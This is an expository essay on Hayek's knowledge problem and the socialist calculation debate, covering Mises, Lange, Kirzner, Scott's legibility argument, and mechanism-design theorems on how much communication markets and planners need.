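# Why central institutions struggle to predict large-scale emergent outcomes, and the case that decentralised systems handle them better

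## The question and the argument in steps

The knowledge problem is Friedrich Hayek's claim that the facts needed to run an economy are never available in full to one mind. Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, developed it in the 1930s and 1940s, during a dispute over whether a socialist state could plan production. The same reasoning applies to central banks, national regulators and the headquarters of large companies, which make decisions for systems whose details they cannot see and have to guess how large numbers of people will respond. Hayek's work supports the general argument that as a system of interacting people grows, a single decision-maker has to rely more and more on forecasts it cannot test, while many separate decision-makers can act on what they know locally and correct their mistakes as they go.

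For example, a planning office that manages a country's shoe supply must decide a year ahead how many pairs the factories will make, in which sizes, and where to deliver them. It must therefore estimate how fast children's feet will grow, how wet the winter will be and whether people will still want last year's boots. If its estimate for boots is too low, the whole country runs short at the same time. In a second country with no such office, thousands of shopkeepers each check their own shelves and reorder what has sold. Nobody knows or calculates how many shoes the country needs. If one shopkeeper orders too many sandals, the mistake hurts that shop but not necessarily the others.

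The comparison is slightly too favourable to the shops. They can reorder only because someone built a shoe factory years earlier, on a guess about demand that nobody could have confirmed by looking at the shelves.

### Terms

A central institution, such as a planning office, is a body whose single decision binds a whole system. Whether a body counts as central depends on the system being considered. The headquarters of a shoe chain is central to its branches but is only one of many parties in the shoe trade. In a decentralised system, many parties decide for themselves and adjust to one another. A market is one kind, but there are others. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that language and most of our cultural inheritance raise the same problem as prices do. Polycentric systems lie between centralised and decentralised ones. They have several partly independent centres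 of authority, often at different levels, as when towns, provinces and a national government each make some of the rules.

An emergent outcome is a feature of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no part intends or contains. In the country of shops, who ends up with which shoes, and at what price, is an emergent outcome. Hayek (1935), in *Collectivist Economic Planning*, pointed out that under competition nobody deliberately solves the big problems that an economic planner would have to solve, because each person attends only to their own affairs. Some emergent outcomes, such as bank runs, are bad.

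A speculative prediction is a forecast that a decision-maker relies on but cannot test before deciding. The planning office's figure for boots is one example. The forecast behind a shopkeeper's order for sandals is another, although the stakes are lower and the shopkeeper learns sooner whether it was right.

People often confuse predicting an outcome, controlling it, and coping with it when it comes. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but not control it. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without a weather forecast. A shopkeeper with a month's spare stock can cope with a cold snap without having foreseen or caused it. The case for decentralised systems is mostly about coping. Shopkeepers are probably worse than a planning office at forecasting national demand for boots, but the argument requires only that they can manage without the forecast. Hayek similarly described the economic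 problem of society as mainly one of rapid adaptation to changes in particular circumstances.

A decentralised system can still be regulated. The shops depend on courts to enforce contracts, and they can obey safety rules without anyone telling them how many boots to stock. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), a history that sides firmly with Hayek, stresses that he thought people could use their own knowledge only if they had private property and freedom of contract under a rule of law. It also discusses the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, who accepts Hayek's critique of planning but still wants the state to intervene at particular points. Participants in a decentralised system don't have to seek profit either. For example, public libraries that each choose their own books form a decentralised system.

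### From calculation to knowledge

The dispute began with a narrower question than Hayek's. After the First World War, the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath, who had run a central planning office in Munich, proposed planning an economy in physical quantities, without money. His fellow Austrian Ludwig von Mises replied in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that planners in such an economy could not tell a good use of resources from a wasteful one. Mises accepted that people under socialism might still trade consumer goods. If they trade one cigar for five cigarettes, the authorities have a price for cigars. But the community owns every machine and every ton of coal, so these are never traded and cannot have a price.

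Mises's example was a new railway, which would make some goods cheaper to move but use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. To know whether the saving exceeds the cost, planners must express all of these in one unit, and without prices they have none. Boettke and colleagues add that platinum might make technically better rails than steel, and only relative prices keep anyone from using it. Mises made an exception for a static economy, in which the same events recur and planners could repeat what had worked. Once things change, he held, planners cannot judge the success of an undertaking either beforehand or afterwards. This is a stronger claim than that they rely on speculative predictions, because a speculative prediction is eventually tested.

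In the 1930s two socialist economists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, answered that a planning board could imitate the market. In Lange's blueprint, as Boettke and colleagues describe it, the state would own the factories, but consumers would spend their money freely and workers would choose their jobs. Managers would set the price equal to marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) and produce the quantity at which average cost is lowest. Prices would change by trial and error in response to stock levels. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, a student at the time, later recalled how convincing this had seemed, since the board needed only to watch its warehouses, cutting prices where goods piled up and raising them where goods ran out.

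That is close to what the shopkeepers do. Lange's central board gets the same signal as the shops, so the shoe example cannot depend on the shops having a signal the board must lack. If the shops do better, the reason must lie in who reads the signal, what else that person knows, and how widely the resulting decision applies.

Hayek's 1940 article *Socialist Calculation* treated two parts of the debate as closed: calculation in physical units, and the proposal that planners should work out all values mathematically. That left the competitive scheme of Lange and his allies. Hayek objected that the marginal cost rule describes the outcome of competition but does not tell managers how to reach it, because managers are not given a list of costs. Firms have to find out what their costs are, and find out again when a supplier fails or a cheaper method turns up. Lange promised a reply that autumn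 but, as Kowalik (1987) recounts in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, addressed the argument only a quarter of a century later, in an essay on computers.

Hayek had been moving towards this since 1937, when he asked how people come to know what they must know for their plans to fit together. In his 1945 essay, he treats the problem of calculation as one of knowledge. He observed that everyone plans, and that the dispute is over who should do it. The answer depends on whether it is easier to give one authority all the relevant knowledge or to give individuals the little extra they need to fit their plans to other people's. He thought the second was far easier. In his best-known example, users of tin economise on it because its price has risen, without knowing why it has risen.

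Writers disagree over whether Mises and Hayek were making one argument or two. Boettke and colleagues treat Hayek as refining Mises, and they describe Mises's problem as already one of knowledge. According to *Ludwig von Mises as Social Rationalist*, however, Mises in his later work repeatedly granted the planners full information, including knowledge of local circumstances, and insisted that they still could not calculate. On this reading, a machine that gathered every relevant fact would answer Hayek's argument but not Mises's. The argument that follows is Hayek's, so it depends on claims about what people can know.

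*Economic calculation* (Denis, 2014) also challenges the idea that only private owners can generate useful prices. Denis searched Mises's main texts for an argument supporting this idea and found only the assertion. Denis argues that calculation requires "several control", meaning that separate parties control separate resources, which is compatible with public ownership. Mises partly concedes this. He considers a coal syndicate selling to an iron syndicate and says that a price can form if each owns its own means of production, though he declines to call the result socialism. Since worker-owned syndicates are not private capitalists, even Mises's version depends more on separate decision-makers than on shareholders.

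Denis also asks what "impossible" meant in this debate. Hayek admitted in 1935 that the mathematical solution involved no logical contradiction, but called it humanly impracticable. That makes the question one of degree, which is hard to settle by theory alone. In 1948 the economist Abram Bergson reported general agreement that Mises's argument, on one interpretation at least, had little force. In 1990, after communism had begun to collapse, Heilbroner declared that Mises had been right. Boettke and colleagues suggest that flattering Soviet statistics had helped to sustain the earlier view. They also complain that the later consensus in Mises's favour has been fading since about 2010.

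### The premises

Put in steps, and stretched from planned economies to central institutions generally, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many people hold the relevant facts in fragments, and some of what they know they cannot fully put into words.
2. Large-scale outcomes arise from the interaction of many choices, and they grow harder to derive from the parts as the system grows.
3. People react to forecasts and policies, and in doing so may change the behaviour that the forecast or policy took for granted.
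4. A central institution must therefore act on speculative predictions, and because its decision binds the whole system, its errors reach everyone at once.
5. Decentralised systems need fewer such predictions.

The conclusion is that, by default, many parties and not one should make the decisions that bear on large-scale emergent outcomes.

Premises (1), (2) and (3) are claims of fact, and each could turn out to be false or true only in some settings. Premise (2) is open to doubt because size sometimes makes prediction easier. An insurer can forecast next year's car accidents quite well without knowing who will crash, and its forecast is better with a million drivers than with a hundred. Hayek accepted that economic totals are steadier than their details but denied that chance errors cancelling out could explain this. He argued that the flow of goods stays steady because people keep adjusting,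 with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. If he is right, a planner who replaces those people is wrong to rely on the totals staying steady. But his argument is about economies and does not automatically apply to every large system.

Premise (4) follows partly from the first three and partly from what a central institution is. Its weak point is the word "must". A planning office could try its new boot allocation in one province before imposing it on the rest, and to that extent it would be acting on a test. The premise holds where trials are impossible or too slow, or where a result from one province is weak evidence about the whole country.

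Premise (5) and the conclusion are both comparisons. Evidence about the failings of central institutions cannot establish either of them, because (1) to (4) could all be true and (5) still false if the shopkeepers were as ignorant as the planning office. Denis, setting out the Austrian account of markets, describes a consumer's purchase as speculative, since the buyer learns what a good is worth only by using it, and an entrepreneur's investment as doubly speculative, since it depends on the consumer's speculation. The person who built the shoe factory made such an investment. A country with fifty shoe manufacturers may well contain more forecasts than a country with one planning office.

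To meet this objection, premise (5) has to claim that decentralised systems need fewer predictions *about the whole system*, rather than fewer predictions in total. It also has to claim that less depends on each of the other predictions and that losses expose bad ones sooner. Even this narrower premise does not always hold. If all fifty manufacturers read the same fashion magazine and bet on the same boot, their errors reach everyone at once, just as the planning office's do.

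Separate decisions can also depend on one another so heavily that they go wrong unless someone coordinates them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers, as in a chain of cafés, and ask who should own the premises and equipment. Ownership affects what each party could earn if cooperation broke down, and therefore how much effort each puts in beforehand. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could secure alone. Central ownership is certain to yield more in total when λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could secure half the return alone, λ must exceed 2.5 to meet this condition. If α is zero, any gain from coordination is enough.

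That result leaves out local knowledge. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add knowledge that only the manager can hold, and without which the café is worthless, local ownership is always better. Their model is therefore not an example of premise (1) holding in full while (5) fails, and it measures total surplus, not the number of predictions. It does identify two opposing forces: how much useful knowledge stays with local people, and how closely their decisions depend on each other. Real systems have some of both, and premise (1) alone doesn't determine which will have the greater effect.

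Premise (5) also does not fully establish the conclusion, because a system might need few predictions and still produce results that nobody wants. Suppose the tanneries that supply the shoe shops foul a river. This happens because the harm falls on people downstream and no shopkeeper loses a sale over it, not because anyone failed to forecast it. The conclusion includes the words "by default" to account for such cases. Whoever wants a single decision for everyone has the burden of proof, but can sometimes meet it.

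## Scattered, local and unspoken knowledge

Premise (1) combines claims of different strength. The weakest, the collection claim, is that a central institution cannot collect the relevant facts before they go out of date. A stronger one, the tacit claim, is that people cannot state some of what they know, even when asked. The strongest, the discovery claim, goes beyond the wording of the premise and is that some of the facts do not exist until people act. Faster reporting would weaken the collection claim but not the discovery claim, so it matters which of them an argument relies on.

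### Knowledge of time and place

In the 1945 essay, Hayek distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, such as how tanning preserves leather. He allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best of it, although someone must first choose the experts. Knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" consists of temporary facts, such as that a machine is idle, a warehouse has spare stock or a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Almost everyone knows some facts of this kind that nobody else does. Hayek thought that putting an idle machine to use could be as valuable to society as knowing a better production technique, and complained that people despised those who made a living from such knowledge.

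Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. By the time a central board learns that the ship has room, the ship may have left. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot", who sees the change and knows what resources are available to respond, should make the decision. But that person knows little about events elsewhere, and the tin example shows how he gets the information he lacks.

Suppose a tin mine closes. A few traders hear of it and buy what tin they can, so the price rises. A cannery that has never heard of the mine sees the higher price and asks its engineers whether a thinner tin coating would work. A maker of pewter mugs decides that it cannot use less tin and pays the higher price. Other users switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those substitutes economise too. Hayek thought it significant that the cause makes no difference to tin users. If someone had instead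 found a profitable new use for tin, the cannery would have seen the same higher price and had the same reason to cut back.

The cannery receives one number from outside, the price, and its engineers never have to share what they know about coatings with anyone outside the cannery. In the newsletter Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling calls prices "knowledge surrogates" because they convey the consequences of what other people have done without conveying what those people know.

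Angry Bear's *Hayek on The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a blog post that admires the essay, observes that Hayek's tin example shows only that tin users move in the right direction. Whether they end up using tin efficiently depends on where they started. If the canneries were using twice as much as they should, a cut of a tenth still leaves them far from the best use. Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, notes in *The Economic Calculation Debate* that a price can also mislead, because one above the level at which supply matches demand may lead producers to make goods they cannot sell at that price.

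Hayek conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect. He later argued that a market should be judged against the other available methods rather than an ideal that no known method can reach. That standard is reasonable, but the tin example describes only one method, so it cannot settle the matter alone. The objection does not refute the collection claim, because tin users could know things that no board could learn in time and still use them poorly.

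### What totals leave out

Hayek argued that if a board asked everyone to report, the reports would reach it as statistics, which statisticians make by lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other ways. A local decision may depend on those differences. Suppose that two districts of the shoe-planning country send in the following figures for boots.

| District | Adult pairs in stock | Adult pairs wanted | Children's pairs in stock | Children's pairs wanted | Total in stock | Total wanted |
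|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| South | 100 | 500 | 900 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The north needs to exchange 400 pairs of adult boots for 400 pairs of children's boots from the south. An office that sees only the last two columns finds both districts in balance and does nothing, so 800 customers go without boots.

The office can ask for sizes. If it records 15 sizes, three widths and four materials, each shop must send in 180 figures, and 2,000 shops must send in 360,000. That would have overwhelmed a planning office in 1945, but a supermarket chain now handles far more. Hayek's statement that such knowledge "by its nature" cannot enter into statistics is therefore too strong for stocks and sizes. It holds better for differences that nobody thought to record, because the office must decide what to record before it knows which differences will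 matter. A shopkeeper who hears that the local school has changed its uniform can act on the news even if the office has no category for it.

Reports may also be false. The Angry Bear post describes how managers under central planning understate what their firms can produce to get easier targets, and how planners then guess how much to correct for this. Honest reporting would solve this problem but not Hayek's, because managers would still be sending in totals.

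James C. Scott, an American political scientist, described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) what happens when officials act on such simplifications. States had to make people "legible" to tax and conscript them, so they imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. In Scott's best-known case, foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony treated a forest as a quantity of timber. They cleared the undergrowth and planted rows of a single species, so that the real forest resembled the one in their tables. The first planting grew well, but the second did badly because the foresters had removed the mixture of plants and animals that kept the soil fertile. The damage took about a century to become clear.

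The forest example goes further than the boots example because the foresters destroyed what their tables omitted, whereas an office that overlooks children's sizes does not change them. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib (2010), calls Scott's book Hayekian and praises a review in which Brad DeLong credited Hayek with insights that Scott had not attributed to him. Scott held that large capitalist firms simplify as governments do, except that the firms' simplifications have to be profitable.

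### A planner who watches for shortages

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) proposed a trial-and-error scheme meant to work without the facts that Hayek said a board could not collect. The board would publish prices for all means of production except labour, and managers would have to treat these as fixed until the board revised them in response to shortages and surpluses. Lange believed this would work even if the board picked its first prices at random.

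A small example shows why he was confident. Suppose that at a price of p the shoe factories ask for 120 − 2p tonnes of leather and the tanneries supply p tonnes. The two quantities match at a price of 40. If the board starts at 30, the factories ask for 60 tonnes and the tanneries supply 30. If the board then raises the price by a sixth of the shortage each time, its next three prices are 35, 37.5 and 38.75, and the shortage halves with every revision. The board gets close to 40 without finding out why anyone wants leather, just as the cannery never finds out about the mine.

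In his 1940 reply, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, Hayek accepted that trial and error could work if conditions stayed roughly constant, but objected that they do not. If the factories' requests grow to 138 − 2p while the board is still revising, the price it needs moves from 40 to 46 and the shortage returns. The board is also slow, because it has to receive and verify reports, clear up contradictions and notify every manager of the new prices. If this takes r days and the board issues a new list every T days, a change that occurs at a random moment takes on average r + T/2 days to affect a price. With 20 days of paperwork and a new list every 90 days, the average delay is 65 days.

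Those figures are only illustrative, and Hayek offered none of his own. He called the size of the difference a matter of practical judgement and found it hard to believe that anyone would doubt it. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), who defend socialist planning but not Lange's version of it, doubted it in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*. They replied that arguments from slow communication and limited data storage were out of date. Better equipment shortens both r and T, so this part of Hayek's answer weakens as technology improves.

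His second complaint is that the board's prices would not be detailed enough, a problem that faster revisions would not fully solve. The board would set one price for each class of goods, since a list with a separate price for every quality, place and moment would be practically endless. A manager who found a special local bargain could not act on it, because the official price would not have changed. Nor would anyone profit from spending extra to relieve a sudden local shortage until the board had raised the price. Most ships, buildings and heavy machines are made to order and hardly fit into classes at all, so for each contract the board would have to examine the calculations of every possible supplier and buyer, or approve whatever figure they gave it.

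Cottrell and Cockshott raise another difficulty with Lange's scheme. While the leather price is 35, factories demand 50 tonnes but only 35 tonnes are available. In a market, the leather goes to whoever pays most. Lange's scheme does not determine which factories get it, and a factory that goes without may fail to supply the next factory in the chain. They conclude that a planned economy needs a consistent plan before trial and error has finished, which Lange's scheme does not provide.

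### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Most of the examples in Hayek's 1945 essay are facts that a person could put in a telegram. The claim that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that it cannot be fully put into words, owes more to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi worked out a rule for staying upright on a bicycle: for a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and reading it is not enough to teach someone to ride.

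In Polanyi's account, a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to something else, as a pianist attends to the music and not to each finger. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay that sides with Hayek, applies this to a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. She is responding to posture, rhythm of speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences these as a single impression and could not list them. The essay also describes a farmer who knows that one corner of a field drains badly, which is a weaker example because the farmer can easily put this into words, so the knowledge is local but not tacit.

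A central institution can sometimes use tacit knowledge that it doesn't have. A board can employ a courier without knowing how to ride a bicycle, because it only has to set the task and judge the result. Lange's managers would likewise have used their own judgement about how to produce at the official prices, so his scheme makes room for a good deal of unspoken knowledge. Tacit knowledge becomes a problem when the board needs to know in advance what people can do, as it does when it sets targets or decides where to build a factory.

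Hayek made this point in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He said that people's useful skills consist largely of an ability to detect certain conditions, and are mostly not ones they could recite in detail or report to a government agency. People can use this ability effectively only once they learn from a market what others want and how urgently. Prices let the bank manager act on her impression without putting it into words, and she can later learn from them whether the loan was a mistake. It is a separate question whether a machine could learn the same skill from recordings of many such meetings.

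### Facts that do not exist until people act

The same lecture contains Hayek's best-known statement of the claim that competition is a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or go unused. He argued that nobody would hold a race if they knew the winner beforehand, and that competition between firms would be just as wasteful if somebody already had the information that economists assume as given. He thought people must also discover through competition which goods are scarce, and even which things are goods, whereas economists usually start from a fixed list of scarce goods.

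Kirzner's work on entrepreneurs covers two meanings of "unknown". In his early work, as Kirzner (1999) recalls in *Creativity and/or Alertness*, the entrepreneur notices an opportunity that others have missed. If leather costs 40 in one town and 50 in another, and moving it costs 3, whoever notices can make a profit of 7. Kirzner calls this alertness. It differs from searching, because a searcher already knows what is missing. *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search* (Teraji, 2021) describes this as the difference between a lack of information and a lack of awareness. Kirzner's example, which the Cosmos essay retells, is a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar.

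However, the marbles and the gap between the two leather prices both existed before anyone noticed them. A central office with a complete list of prices could find every such gap by subtraction. Alertness of this kind shows that people overlook facts, which is a weaker claim than that the facts do not yet exist. Only Kirzner's later extension of the idea fully supports the discovery claim. It covers production that takes time, where an entrepreneur may bring about the future he foresees.

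The Sony Walkman is a plausible example. According to the Cosmos essay, Sony co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars. The company's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but Morita launched one in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. The essay argues that people came to want a Walkman partly because it existed. If so, a planner with every survey answer would have had an accurate record of opinion and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

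The Walkman is weak evidence because it is a single success chosen in hindsight. The surveys may also have missed a wish that people already had because they asked poor questions. Within Sony, the decision was centralised, since a founder overruled his staff. It counts as decentralised only because it bound nobody outside the company. If the Walkman had failed, Sony would have borne most of the loss and rival firms could have carried on.

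Private firms face this problem too. Lange himself wrote, in his late essay on computers, that a new television industry creates the demand for television sets and not the other way round, under capitalism and socialism alike. No firm could have looked up the demand for the Walkman in advance. Any advantage decentralised systems have in discovery must come from having more people who can try something without first persuading everyone else.

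Cottrell and Cockshott think that a planned economy could arrange this too. They propose an "innovation budget", a fixed share of the society's labour that enterprises and groups with new ideas could apply for. Two or more parallel agencies would decide on applications, so that an idea rejected by one could get another chance. If each agency independently rejected a good but odd idea nine times in ten, the idea would have a 10% chance of finding support with one agency, 19% with two and about 65% with ten. The proposal therefore answers the discovery claim to the extent that it divides the decision among several bodies.

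Ten agencies would also let through more bad ideas, so something must stop them. An article from the Mises Institute criticises Kirzner for neglecting this, because his system has profits and missed opportunities but no losses, whereas Mises thought it essential that markets eliminate entrepreneurs who keep misjudging what consumers will want. Cottrell and Cockshott would let planners close uneconomic enterprises, though planners who approved a project may be reluctant to close it. Even profitable discoveries can do harm. Ulrich Witt argues in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) that if nobody can predict the consequences of innovation, nobody can assume they will be good, and that this undercuts market liberals who reject redistribution and environmental concerns outright.

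Hayek admitted that, in the cases that matter, nobody can directly test the claim that competition discovers facts, because an observer who does not already know the facts cannot tell how many competition has missed. He said people could check only whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others, and he thought the history of civilisation strongly confirmed that they do. But these societies also differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports his view without showing that competition is the cause.

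Kiesling follows Esteban Thomsen's *Prices and Knowledge* (1992) in distinguishing a complexity knowledge problem from a contextual one. The complexity problem is that relevant knowledge is private and scattered, which is roughly the collection claim. The contextual problem is that some relevant knowledge does not exist outside the market. Kiesling counts tacit knowledge as contextual and gives riding a bicycle as an example, but people can know how to ride a bicycle without a market, so the tacit and discovery claims are better kept apart.

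Her example from regulation fits the contextual problem more closely. For over a century, most American households have bought electricity from a legal monopoly at a fixed price based on its average cost. No rival could offer a different contract, so neither the supplier nor the regulator learned what customers would have paid for power at a particular hour, or which of them would have accepted a less convenient service for a lower bill. Many customers probably never had reason to consider these questions themselves.

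### Large firms

Large companies appear to be a counterexample. A reader of the Angry Bear post objected that firms regularly solve huge planning problems, often by hiding price changes from their own divisions, and that they need only a good enough answer. Readers of the Econlib post made a similar argument about Walmart, whose head office learns from checkout scanners what customers are buying in every store. This is a strong objection to the collection claim in its original form because, for goods already on the shelves, a centre can now gather within hours the information Hayek thought it could not gather.

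Hayek's defenders in that exchange replied that Walmart has data only on the consumer goods it sells. It buys them at prices that other firms' decisions have helped to set, and its data are a poor guide to how customers would respond to something quite unlike their past choices. Hayek had argued similarly in 1945 that even a large, highly mechanised factory depends on an outside market for roof tiles, stationery and countless other things that its own plans cannot provide. Scanner data therefore do little to weaken the discovery claim. Other companies are also still free to make the next Walkman if one head office misses it, but not if a planning board for the whole economy does.

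Large firms also face the knowledge problem internally. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer regards this as a technical trade-off, while the managers who would recognise a privacy issue do not know that it happens. More reporting would not necessarily close this gap. The developer could state the fact in one sentence and has no motive to hide it, but does not see why anyone would want to know, and no price inside the company draws attention to it. The argument is conceptual, and Gogoll does not measure how often such cases arise.

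## How much must be communicated to coordinate many decisions

Hayek's tin users need to know only the price of tin, whereas a board deciding for them would have to know about every coating, mug and substitute. Premise (5) relies heavily on this contrast, but Hayek never measured it. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had studied with Hayek at the London School of Economics, worked out how to measure it, and since the 1970s economists and computer scientists have used his approach to prove theorems. Some of these theorems support Hayek more firmly than his own examples do. Others show that in some situations, finding the right prices takes as much communication as sending a full report to the centre.

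### Counting messages

Hurwicz described both markets and planning offices as systems in which people send messages and a rule turns those messages into an allocation of goods. The message space is the set of signals that the parties exchange to reach that allocation. Economists usually measure its size by how many separate numbers a message has to contain.

Albrecht (2023), in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, counts the numbers that must be communicated in a market with three buyers, who would pay up to $3, $2 and $1 for an item, and three sellers, whose costs are $0, $1 and $2. An oracle who knows all this announces a price of $1.50 and says that the two buyers with the highest valuations and the two sellers with the lowest costs should trade, while the others stay out. Each person then checks, against their own valuation or cost, whether they could do better at that price. If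 all six say they could not, an outsider who knows none of the valuations or costs can be sure that the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The oracle has announced one price and six trades, one for each person, but only six numbers are needed because purchases must equal sales, so the last trade follows from the others.

Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, gives the count for N people and L goods. Only relative prices matter, so L − 1 prices are enough. Each person has to stay within a budget, so L − 1 of their trades determine the remaining one, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's. The total is

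(L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1).

Albrecht's example has six people and two goods, one of which is money, so it needs 6 × (2 − 1) = 6 numbers. A thousand people trading fifty goods need 1,000 × (50 − 1) = 49,000 numbers, or 49 each. To report their full preferences, each person would have to rank every possible combination of goods, and since amounts can vary continuously, no finite list of numbers would be enough. Even if each good came in only ten possible amounts, each person would have 10⁵⁰ combinations to rank.

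Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that a mechanism must use at least as many numbers as competitive prices do if it is always to reach an efficient outcome in this setting. James Jordan proved in 1982 that only the market mechanism achieves this minimum, provided that nobody may end up worse off than they began. Maskin (2015) writes in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* that any other mechanism that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off must make consumers either report more or know more. The theorems cover people who exchange fixed stocks of goods and care only about their own consumption. Their preferences must also be convex, which roughly means that they like mixtures at least as much as extremes. The theorems have to exclude dictatorship, because giving everything to one person is technically efficient and requires no messages.

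Segal explains why fewer numbers cannot work by considering people who each spend fixed shares of their budget on the L goods. Each person's shares add up to one, so L − 1 numbers describe one person and N(L − 1) describe N people. Anyone who sees the prices and the trades can calculate these shares, so two groups with different shares cannot have the same equilibrium. A mechanism that used fewer numbers would have to use the same message for some of these groups, and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

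The count also needs a rule against packing two numbers into one. A trader could combine 0.25 and 0.73 as 0.2753 by alternating their digits, but a small error in the combined number could then greatly change the two numbers recovered from it. Theorists therefore allow only codes in which small errors stay small, or impose a similar condition. Walker showed in *On the informational size of message spaces* that the Mount–Reiter result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he found most appealing, but not under others.

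The amount of information that must be communicated doesn't depend on who announces the prices. Albrecht accepts that a planner could communicate as little information as the market does by copying it exactly, but asks what use the planner would then be. In *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, Chander (1983) proved a similar minimum for a procedure based on an early proposal for socialist planning. The theorems therefore count against a board that collects everyone's preferences, but hardly at all against Lange's trial-and-error scheme.

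### Items that people want together

The cannery can respond to a higher price by using slightly less tin, but many decisions do not allow such small adjustments. Suppose a shop has one left boot and one right boot. A walker would pay £30 for the pair and nothing for a single boot, while a window dresser would pay £20 for either boot but nothing more for both. The walker should get both boots, because £30 is more than £20, but separate prices for each boot cannot achieve this. Each boot must cost at least £20 to deter the window dresser, and the walker will not pay £40 for the pair. The shop has to price the bundle, for example by charging £25 whether the customer takes one boot or two.

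*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure certain to find the most valuable allocation must also reveal supporting prices, at which everyone would choose what the procedure gives them. These prices may differ from person to person and may apply to whole bundles of goods.

Suppose two shops want the last pair of boots, and an official questions them until she is certain that the first shop should get the boots. If the answers show that the boots are worth at least 50 to the first shop and at most 40 to the second, then at any price between 40 and 50 the first would buy and the second would decline. Without such a gap, the official could not be certain. For example, if the first shop's value might be 40 and the second's might be 50, she could not rule out that combination, because each shop answers only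 from its own valuation. Anyone who reads the answers can therefore work out a price, even if the official never mentions one. This holds even if both shops are completely honest.

So far this supports Hayek, because it means nobody can find a perfectly efficient allocation without also discovering prices. But there may be a very large number of prices to discover. L indivisible items can form 2^L − 1 non-empty bundles, because each item is either in a bundle or out of it. Three radio licences, for the north, centre and south of a country, make seven bundles: three single licences, three pairs and the full set. Thirty licences make 1,073,741,823. Nisan and Segal show that when two bidders' preferences could take any form, an efficient procedure must reveal a price for every bundle. This takes as much communication as having one bidder tell the other what every bundle is worth to her and letting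 the other choose the allocation.

Accepting a less than perfect result does not always avoid the need for heavy communication. With two bidders, a seller who auctions everything as a single lot is guaranteed at least half of the possible value. To guarantee more than that with 40 items, the bidders would have to send about 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take 164 years of continuous typing. A modern network could carry that in less than an hour, but each extra item roughly doubles the amount, and the bidders still have to decide what all those combinations of items are worth to them.

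These results are for the worst case. If the items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a bidder want the others less, a single price for each item is enough, and bidders can find those prices with a manageable amount of communication. If the items are identical, a close approximation takes far less communication than a perfect answer. But Nisan and Segal call the condition that items be substitutes very restrictive. Hayek's tin users meet a similar condition, but companies that need neighbouring licences do not, and for them the market loses much of its advantage in communication. This does not give a planning board an advantage, because it would have to discover the same prices.

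### One report or several rounds

Procedures also differ in whether people can respond to what others have said. In an example from Segal, two people want one object, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values requires four bits (yes-or-no answers), two from each person. But suppose the first person says only whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the second then decides who gets the object. If she says "low", he takes it unless his own value is 0. If she says "high", he takes it only if his value is 3. The object always goes to someone who values it at least as much as the other does, and the procedure uses only two bits.

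The saving can be far greater in large systems. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) models a centralised system as one in which everyone reports to a planner at once and the planner then decides. In a market, people respond to one another over several rounds. In the paper's simplest case, there are n people and n items, and each person wants one item from a private list of acceptable ones. If everyone may send only a short report, the planner can match very few people. People do not know which of their acceptable items others also want, so they cannot tell the planner what would be most useful.

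An auction solves this by letting people find out which items are contested. All prices start at zero. In each round, everyone without an item names the one that offers them the best value at current prices, choosing at random between ties. Each named item goes to one of the people who named it, and its price rises slightly. Contested items become expensive, so people with alternatives choose those instead. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to come close to the best matching grows only with the logarithm of n.

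They also calculate that, ignoring constant factors, a procedure with k rounds can guarantee a fraction 1/n^(1/(k+1)) of the best possible number of matches. For a million people, that is a thousandth after one round, a hundredth after two and a tenth after five. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (2017), a follow-up, reports that the number of rounds needed for an efficient matching grows at least as fast as log log n. Log log n grows very slowly, since squaring the number of people adds only one to it in base 2.

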